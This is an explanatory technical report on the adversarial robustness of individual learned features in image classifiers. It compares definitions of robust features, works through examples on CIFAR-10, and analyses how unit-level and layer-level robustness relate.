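# Adversarial robustness of individual learned features and its effect on neural network training

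## Neurons, features, small perturbations and mutual information

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Researchers mostly study it as a property of the whole network, by attacking the input and counting wrong final answers. But a network computes its answer from many intermediate quantities, called features, and the same change to an image can barely change one feature while pushing another far from its normal value. So one can also ask how robust a single feature is, and how training and accuracy on new data differ when the features are robust or fragile.

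Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They showed that a barely visible change to an image could make a trained classifier misclassify it. In the same paper, they separately examined what individual neurons in such classifiers respond to.

### Layers, units and features

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to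 lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's output, so a layer that outputs 512 numbers has 512 units. Convolutional networks apply each small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and the whole channel counts as one unit.

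A feature is something more general. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as any function from the input space to the real numbers, $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}$. The activation of a unit is a feature, since each input gives one number. So is the difference between two units' activations, and so is a score for how furry the animal in the picture is, whether or not any network computes it. (People also use the word for the pattern in the image itself, the fur; *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows both uses.)

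A representation is the list of all the features that a layer computes, $\phi(x) = (f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x))$. Most work on robust features looks at the second-to-last layer, because only a weighted sum separates it from the answer. With two classes, which Ilyas and colleagues label $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x)\Big),$$

where the $w_j$ are weights and $b$ is a constant.

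This report distinguishes features from neurons because nothing in training forces a network to represent one meaningful quantity with one neuron. Szegedy and colleagues collected the held-out images that activated a unit most strongly and found that those images had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom for one unit in a network for handwritten digits. They then chose a random direction $v$ and ranked images by the weighted sum $\langle\phi(x), v\rangle$ over all units in the layer. The top images had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and not in its individual coordinates.

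This was a judgement by eye on the top few images, so it is fairly weak evidence that units are not special. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, so units probably are somewhat special. But a definition of "feature" that excluded directions across several units would miss a lot, especially because a layer can represent more features than it has units (superposition).

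### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to do the most damage, and the altered input is an adversarial example. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

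Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a small perturbation can have a large effect by considering a single unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the sum by $w^\top\eta$. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the sum increases most when every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, because every contribution is then positive. With $n$ pixels and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the increase is $\epsilon m n$. For 10,000 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, this is 0.7. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical change in the sum is about $0.007\times 0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.007$, a hundred times smaller.

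Real networks are also far more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

Over such short distances, a deep network often behaves much like a weighted sum, so the same method works with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights: $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient computation.

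### Norms and the budget

Two norms are the standard measures of a perturbation's size. The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed under the chosen norm, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used.

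Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the two usual CIFAR-10 budgets, $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Changing all 3,072 values by the full $8/255$ produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, over three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that training against one kind of perturbation may do little against another.

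### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss low on the data as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it low on the worst version of each input within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

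In the maximization inside the brackets, the attacker looks for the allowed $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss on this input. The trainer handles the minimization outside the brackets. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
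2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value by a fixed small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than $\epsilon$ away from the original, move it back to the edge of the allowed range (the projection). Return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with a step of 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The extra gradient computations mean that this method can require up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

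Mądry and colleagues tested the inner loop by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that an attacker who also relies on gradients won't do much better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that gradients could still miss a rare, much worse perturbation. The number of steps also matters. When they trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at large perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

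The theoretical justification for the outer step is Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD only finds approximate maxima, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

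Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each one within the budget. Real attacks can miss perturbations that would cause errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

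Ordinary training produces high accuracy on clean images but almost none under attack. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, trained VGG-19, a standard image classifier, to 93.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD with a budget of $8/255$ succeeded against it 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training closes part of the gap but lowers clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

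Later models do better on both counts. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which covers models published up to 2024, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at $8/255$ under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of that 5.9-point difference comes from differences in architecture rather than robustness itself.

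Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target at this budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, extrapolated from models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of those images no longer fit their original label.

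Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because of the features they learn. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, including some that an attacker can easily manipulate to cause errors. A feature is robust, roughly, if it still correlates with the label under attack.

### Entropy and mutual information

Correlation is one way to say how much a feature has to do with the label. Information theory offers another, which also works for whole lists of features. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a label $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

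$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely classes, as in CIFAR-10, give $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A label that never varies has an entropy of zero.

The mutual information between a feature $F$ and the label is the average drop in uncertainty about the label once somebody knows the feature: $I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|F)$. The second term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a data set is half pandas and half gibbons, and a feature takes only two values, high and low, with these joint probabilities:

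| | Panda | Gibbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature high | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Feature low | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before anyone looks at the feature, the uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit. If the feature is high, the chance of a panda is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and the chance of a gibbon is 0.2, which leaves $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$ bits. If it is low, the two chances swap and the remaining uncertainty is the same. So the mutual information is $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ bits. Bits and accuracy are different scales, so a feature can point to the right animal four times out of five and still carry only 0.28 bits.

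Mutual information can't be negative and can't exceed the entropy of the label. It also ignores direction: a feature that is high for every gibbon and low for every panda carries the full 1 bit, exactly like its mirror image, even though a classifier that expects high to mean panda would get every picture wrong. For a representation the formula stays the same, with the whole list of feature values in place of $F$. (Real activations are continuous and a layer has hundreds of them, so in practice estimating these quantities from data is much harder than filling in a table.)

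### Resisting an attack together or separately

An attacker on a network gets one perturbation per input, and the same perturbation applies to every feature in the layer. Measuring how far each feature can move on its own allows a different worst-case perturbation for each one. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the features are $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$. Either feature can move by $2\epsilon$, but the perturbation that moves $f_1$ that far changes both numbers by the same amount, so $f_2$ does not change. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about classifier outputs. Usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class, so a penalty that treats the classes as separately attackable overestimates the damage.

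The error can also go the other way. If a hundred features can each move by only 0.01, each one looks stable, but a perturbation that moves them all by that amount in the same direction shifts their sum by 1.

Suri and Evans measure how much a network depends on a given neuron by changing the neuron's output directly, without altering the image, and recording the smallest change that flips the classification. A neuron for which this change is small can still be hard to influence through the image, but often it isn't. When they searched for image perturbations that targeted only the most sensitive neuron, they fooled the ordinary VGG-19 34.1% of the time.

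We could require that, when a network is attacked, a layer as a whole still supports the right answer, or that each feature separately keeps its value or its link to the label. How far does meeting one requirement help meet the other, and how much harder does each make training?

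## What it means for a single feature to be robust

Some definitions of robustness require a feature to keep its value under attack, and others require it to keep its link to the label. Neither kind measures how much the network's output depends on the feature, though people often confuse this dependence with robustness. For example, a feature whose value is easy to change by altering the image may have almost no influence on the output, and one that is hard to change may determine it.

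### Moving a feature and relying on it

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measure how far an attacker can move a unit $f_i$ on an image $x$:

$$s_i(x,\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} |f_i(x) - f_i(x+\delta)|.$$

They then averaged this maximum over many images, and the result can be called movability. To find the maximum, they used PGD to try both raising and lowering the unit, and kept the best of 100 runs. PGD can miss the largest movement, so measured movability is a lower bound on the true value.

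Reliance is about the other half of the path, from the unit to the answer. The measure that Suri and Evans use, the smallest direct change $\Delta$ that flips the classification, has a simple formula in the second-to-last layer. If the network gives the winning class $y$ a score of $l_y$ and a rival class $\hat{y}$ a score of $l_{\hat{y}}$, and $W_{i,y}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to class $y$, then

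$$\Delta = \frac{l_y - l_{\hat{y}}}{W_{i,\hat{y}} - W_{i,y}}.$$

The numerator is the top class's lead over the competing class, and the denominator is how fast that lead shrinks as the unit's value rises. A small $\Delta$ means that the prediction relies heavily on the unit.

For example, suppose that "panda" leads "gibbon" by 2 points. Unit A has a weight of $-0.3$ to panda and $0.5$ to gibbon, so the lead disappears once A rises by $2/0.8 = 2.5$. Unit B has weights of $-0.01$ and $0.01$, so it would have to rise by 100 to erase the lead. If an attacker can raise A by at most 0.4 and B by at most 20, B is fifty times easier to move. But the two are about equally dangerous, because moving A removes at most 0.32 points of the lead and moving B removes at most 0.4. Movability or reliance alone would make one unit look far more dangerous than the other.

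In trained networks, the two quantities tend to go together, but only loosely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network to make it predict a chosen class. They ranked the units of the second-to-last layer by how much the attack changed them, and again by how much they contributed to the chosen class's score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across classes and averaged 0.43.

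The real relationship may be weaker than that, because the method itself creates part of the correlation. The attack targeted the class score, so it pushed hardest on units with large weights to that class. Zhang and colleagues also calculated each unit's contribution (its value times its weight) on the attacked image, where units that had moved up had larger values as a result.

More surprisingly, Guo and colleagues found that small image changes can strongly alter the responses of individual neurons in a monkey's brain, even though the monkey recognises objects reliably. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, and searched for small image changes that altered the response at individual recording sites. With a perturbation of average $\ell_2$ length 4.0, they could make a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category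 as to one from its most preferred. For comparison, changing one pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73. At the perturbation sizes they compared, the monkey's neurons were slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks.

Yet primate vision seems robust to changes this small. Guo and colleagues suggest that either it is less robust than people assume, or something corrects the errors across the population of neurons or at a later stage. If the errors are corrected, the animal's judgement doesn't rely much on any one of these neurons. The result makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that movable units can support a robust answer, but it doesn't prove it, because the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

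### Definitions based on the feature's value

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, define a robust feature as one whose value rarely changes much. For a budget $\epsilon$, a tolerance $t$ and a failure rate $p$, the feature $f$ is robust on a data distribution $D$ if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ has } \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le\epsilon \text{ and } |f(x)-f(x')|\ge t\,\big] \le p.$$

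If $f$ is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, and $t=1$, an attack can lower its accuracy by at most $p$.

A constant feature passes this test, so Garg and colleagues also require the feature to vary across the data. They mostly work with a version for a whole data set of $n$ points, in which the attacker may move every point by up to $\epsilon$. The vector of $n$ feature values must then change by at most $t$ in $\ell_2$ norm, and the squared deviations of the original values from their mean must add up to 1. The second condition fixes the standard deviation at $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a tolerance of $t=0.01$ guarantees that at least 99% of the feature values change by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

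They give a simple example of a feature that passes. Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most $4\epsilon$ apart and points in different clusters at least $10\epsilon$ apart. Connect every pair of points within $6\epsilon$ of each other, and give one value to each connected group. An attack changes any distance by at most $2\epsilon$, so points in the same cluster stay within $6\epsilon$ and points in different clusters stay at least $8\epsilon$ apart. The groups therefore stay the same, and so do the feature's values. For messier data, they build a similar graph and choose the values so that connected points differ as little as possible.

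This definition doesn't use the label, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that meets it may be unrelated to the label. For example, the two clusters could be daytime and night-time photographs in a task about animals. But leaving out the label lets them prove a limit on how robust any sufficiently varied feature can be on a given data set, which also limits the robustness of every classifier. The limit is mainly of theoretical interest, because in many practical settings it is informative only for extremely large data sets.

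Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, work with features that have a finite list of possible outputs, and they don't allow the output to change at all. A function $F$ is robust over a set of inputs $P$ if

$$F(x) = F(z)\quad\text{for every } x \in P \text{ and every } z \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

Their main example is the dominant colour of a traffic sign. A program finds the sign, assigns each pixel to the nearest of red, blue and yellow, and takes a weighted vote. They searched the edges of the allowed region around images of stop signs, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the output did not change for about 75% of the images. The failures were mostly poor-quality images, such as very dark ones.

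The set $P$ is essential because a feature with a finite list of outputs can't be robust at every image unless it is constant. Small steps can turn any image into any other, so a non-constant feature must switch outputs somewhere along the way, and images next to the switch are never robust. If a feature compares a number $g(x)$ with a threshold, it is robust at an image exactly when the attacker can't push $g$ across the threshold. Whether the feature counts as robust overall therefore depends on how many images lie close to the threshold.

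An earlier paper, *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (Eykholt and Prakash, 2018), tries to allow for changes that alter the right answer. It compares the feature with an oracle, such as a person who names the sign's true colour. An input counts as adversarial if the feature gets it wrong but gets some nearby input with the same true colour right, and a resilient feature has no such inputs. A feature can therefore be resilient without being accurate. For example, a function that always outputs "red" is wrong on every blue sign, but it has no adversarial inputs because it is also wrong on every nearby blue sign.

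### Definitions based on the label

Ilyas and colleagues start from the label, $y = \pm 1$. They first shift and scale every feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

(If the correlation is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.) It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input:

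$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the true label on clean data, but an attack makes that correlation negative. The feature therefore helps an ordinary classifier on clean data and misleads it under attack.

Later work has adapted these definitions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* applies them to single units in the second-to-last layer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) extends them to many classes by giving a feature one score per class and averaging the score of the correct class. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023) apply the attacked version to a block of layers, using a function to turn the block's outputs into a label.

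Ilyas and colleagues' definition counts only changes in a feature's value that make classification worse. Suppose a feature is higher for pandas than for gibbons, and an attack can double it on pandas but can't lower it, and can lower it on gibbons but can't raise it. The feature is robust by this definition but fragile by Garg and colleagues' definition.

The definition also uses an average with a cut-off at zero. If an attack reduces a feature's correlation with the label from 0.70 to 0.01, the feature still counts as robust for a small enough $\gamma$. Calling a feature "robust" in this sense is therefore not very informative without the values of $\rho$ and $\gamma$.

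### The linear case

All of this becomes concrete for a feature that is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w\cdot\delta$, whatever the image. The best $\ell_2$ attack points $\delta$ in the same direction as $w$, and the best $\ell_\infty$ attack is the sign-based one that Goodfellow and colleagues described. The largest shifts under the two budgets are

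$$\epsilon\|w\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon\|w\|_1 = \epsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Whether a shift is large depends on what separates the classes. With two equally common classes, a feature's usefulness is half the gap between its class means, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack simply subtracts the largest shift, in the same units:

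$$\text{usefulness under attack} = \frac{\tfrac12(\text{gap between class means}) - \text{largest shift}}{\sigma}.$$

The largest shift an attacker can cause in a linear feature is the same for every image and in both directions, so the feature stays useful under attack exactly when that shift is less than half the gap.

Here are three invented features for CIFAR-10-sized images, with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and the usual budgets of $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. The first is average brightness, with a weight of $1/3072$ on every value. The second is the value of a single pixel. The third is a fine checkerboard pattern, with weights of $+1/3072$ and $-1/3072$. (The shifts ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

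| Feature | Class means | Half the gap | Largest $\ell_\infty$ shift | Largest $\ell_2$ shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| One pixel | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Checkerboard | −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

Brightness is robust under both budgets. The single pixel is robust under the $\ell_\infty$ budget but fragile under the $\ell_2$ budget, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole perturbation on that pixel. The checkerboard is robust under the $\ell_2$ budget but fragile under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once, and the changes add up.

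A robust feature can still be a weak predictor. Suppose that brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. Its usefulness is then only 0.24, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces this to 0.09. A classifier that used only brightness would get about 60% of clean images right, and about 54% under attack. Brightness meets the definition of Ilyas and colleagues even though the attack removes more than half of its usefulness.

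For features in a deep network, the largest shift differs from image to image, and the attacker may be able to raise a feature further than they can lower it. Comparing the largest shift with the class gap is still a useful rough guide, but the attacker's largest shift now has to be searched for because no exact formula gives it.

### Hard cases

The table below uses some awkward features to show what each definition leaves out. The last column is for Guo and colleagues' movability measure, which they divide by the unit's standard deviation on clean images.

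| Feature | Garg and colleagues, no variation rule | Eykholt and colleagues | Ilyas and colleagues | Guo and colleagues, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Robust | Robust | Not useful | Undefined |
| Divided by 1,000 | Looks more robust | No change | No change | No change |
| Stable but unrelated to the label | Robust | Robust | Not useful | Hard to move |
| Robust in one norm only | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm |

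Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that a constant function is robust by their definition, and treat accuracy as a separate goal. Garg and colleagues exclude constant functions with their variation rule. Ilyas and colleagues scale features to a variance of 1, which is impossible for a constant, and even without scaling, a constant has no correlation with the label.

Features that are nearly constant cause more trouble in practice. A unit that outputs 1 on one image in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an attack that switches it on moves it by 100 standard deviations. This makes the unit look extremely fragile. It may be, but this figure depends more on how rarely the unit is active than on how easy it is to move.

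Reliance has a similar problem. Suri and Evans ranked 512 units by $\Delta$ and attacked them one at a time. In the adversarially trained networks, the attacks succeeded less often as $\Delta$ rose, but only up to around the 400th unit. They explain that the remaining units hardly vary over the data set, so no input is likely to produce the change that $\Delta$ requires.

Any definition of robustness that uses a fixed tolerance has a scale problem. If we divide a unit's output by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network computes the same answers. But the unit now moves a thousand times less, so it could pass a test that it failed before. Reliance changes too. In the panda example, unit A could move by 0.4 and needed to move by 2.5. After rescaling, it can move by 0.0004 and needs to move by 0.0025. The attacker can close 16% of the lead through A in both cases, so we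 can compare units by this ratio, but not by either number alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation solves the problem for movability. Guo and colleagues did this and found that units in an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier moved on average by more than ten times their standard deviation on clean images. Units in adversarially trained versions moved much less.

Zhang and colleagues instead divide the change in a unit's output by the size of its output on the clean image. This also removes the factor of 1,000, but adding 100 to a unit and subtracting the effect in the next layer makes the ratio much smaller without changing what the network computes. The ratio also becomes very large when the clean output is close to zero. In one layer of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 1.54 before the ReLU and 20.59 after it, probably because the ReLU sets so many clean outputs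 to zero. The standard deviation is the better choice, despite its problem with rarely active units.

Whether a stable feature unrelated to the label should count as robust depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to check whether a layer gives a steady description of the image, there is no reason to exclude the feature. For classification, the feature is useless on its own, and only the definition of Ilyas and colleagues accounts for this.

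Correlation with the label can miss features that matter. Suppose two independent features are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature is correlated with the label, so neither is "useful", yet together they determine it completely. Each feature's mutual information with the label is also zero, so only a measure computed on both features together can detect the link.

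A feature can be robust in one norm and not in another. This is a fact about the feature, so no definition can fix it. The pixel and the checkerboard are each robust under one of two standard budgets and not under the other. Suri and Evans cite a result that in simple statistical settings no model can be robust to $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations at the same time. Their own measure avoids choosing a norm, but only because it changes the unit directly and ignores how an attacker would reach it.

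### A repaired definition and what it still misses

A sound claim that a feature is robust has to state the norm and budget of the attack, and the feature has to vary on clean data. The largest shift the attack causes in the feature should be given in units of the feature's standard deviation. If the claim is about classification, it also has to report the feature's correlation with the label both before and during the attack. How much the network relies on the feature should be measured separately, because a change in the later layers can alter that reliance without altering the feature.

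Even this version doesn't identify where a feature's fragility comes from. Goh built useful, non-robust linear features in two ways, and the definition of Ilyas and colleagues treats both alike. In the first, the feature is a sum of many fragile features that are each barely useful, and the useful signal itself is fragile. Take 25 uncorrelated features with a usefulness of 0.1 each, and suppose that an $\ell_2$ attack can shift each by one standard deviation. If their weight vectors are at right angles and their standard deviations are equal, the sum has a usefulness of 0.5, but the attack can still shift it by one standard deviation, which makes its usefulness under attack $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$.

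A useful feature can also count as non-robust through contamination by a useless one. Suppose an attack can shift a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.8 by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and we add an uncorrelated, useless feature that the attack can shift by 3. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$, and the attacker can shift it by at least $(3-0.2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.98$. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

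Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that contamination can't explain their experiments, in which classifiers learned from deliberately mislabelled images. Goh agrees that the experiments separate the two cases, and says that finding a short definition that does so is an open problem. The distinction matters especially for single units, because a unit that mixes several signals can be fragile even when another unit, or a direction across several units, carries the useful signal robustly.

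## When robust features make a robust representation

Inferring that a layer is robust because an attacker can barely move any single unit requires extra conditions, and so does inferring that the units are stable because the layer is. Linear features are enough to show what those conditions are.

### How far one perturbation can move a layer

Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx$, where each row $w_i$ holds one unit's weights and has length 1. An input perturbation $\delta$ changes unit $i$ by $w_i\cdot\delta$. If the $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible change to any unit is $\epsilon$, so all the units are equally sensitive when measured individually.

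The layer as a whole changes by the vector $W\delta$, and the greatest length this vector can have is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\|W\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}(W).$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. For $n$ rows of length 1, it lies between 1 and $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 units and a budget of 0.5, the layer's output can change by up to 0.5 if the rows are orthogonal and by up to $10\times 0.5 = 5$ if they are identical. Measuring units one at a time cannot reveal this difference.

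Most layers fall somewhere in between. If every pair of rows has the same dot product $c$, then $\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{1+99c}$ for 100 units.

| Dot product of each pair of rows | Largest singular value | Largest shift of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 7.11 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

An overlap of 0.1 between two units would look negligible, but across 100 units it more than triples the distance the layer can move.

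The orthogonal layer moves so little because each unit's worst perturbation lies along its own weights, and a single perturbation can't point in all of those directions at once. The squares of the units' movements add up to at most $\epsilon^2 = 0.25$, so the attacker can move one unit by 0.5 and leave the other 99 where they were, or move all 100 by 0.05. If the rows are identical, all the units share the same worst direction, and one perturbation can move every unit by its maximum.

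Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derive the same formula for networks with several outputs. They consider an attacker who wants to raise the average loss over $M$ outputs with a very small perturbation, and they treat the gradients of the separate losses as random vectors with mean zero. If every pair of gradients has correlation $c$, the network's vulnerability is proportional to $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)c)/M}$. A network with 100 outputs is therefore a tenth as vulnerable as a network with one if the gradients are uncorrelated, and equally vulnerable if they are identical. In a trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the gradient of the joint loss shrank as they included more pixels.

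This protects only against an attacker who has to damage all the outputs. Mao and colleagues point out that an attack on one task harms that task more than a joint attack does. Similarly, someone attacking a classifier needs to move only the weighted sum of units that separates the top two classes, not every unit.

A large shift may not be dangerous, because the signal can grow too. Suppose that in each of the 100 units, half the gap between the class means is 1. Half the distance between the class means of the whole layer is then 10, whether the rows are identical or orthogonal. The identical units can move by 5, so the ratio of signal to shift is 2, the same as for a single unit. The orthogonal units can move by only 0.5, so their ratio is 20. Copying a unit therefore has no effect on robustness, while adding units that carry the same signal in new directions makes the layer much harder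 to attack under an $\ell_2$ budget.

When an image is perturbed, a feature with a finite list of outputs, such as the dominant colour of a traffic sign, either changes or stays the same, and failures in different features can add up. If each of 20 such features stays the same on 98% of images, the whole set stays the same on 98% if all the failures fall on the same images, but on only 60% if they all fall on different ones. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found a comparable pattern for whole layers, although it altered the weights rather than the input. Networks that tolerated a reset of any one of several layers generally did not tolerate a reset of all of them together.

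### Fragile units in a stable layer

A limit on the absolute change in a layer also applies to each of its units. If the layer can move by at most 0.5, then each unit can move by at most 0.5, because no coordinate of a vector can be larger in magnitude than the vector's length.

But a unit's signal may be much smaller than that. Suppose half the gap between the class means is 2 for unit A and 0.1 for unit B. An attacker who shifts B by the full 0.5 moves it five times the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes. B is fragile by any definition that compares the shift with the signal, yet the layer still supports the right answer through A.

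A layer can even be robust when none of its units is. Suppose an input consists of three numbers, each equal to the label $y=\pm1$, and three units report their signs. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 1.2 can flip any one of the units, which takes a change of just over 1. Flipping two takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, so a majority vote is always right. (With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.2, all three flip at once.)

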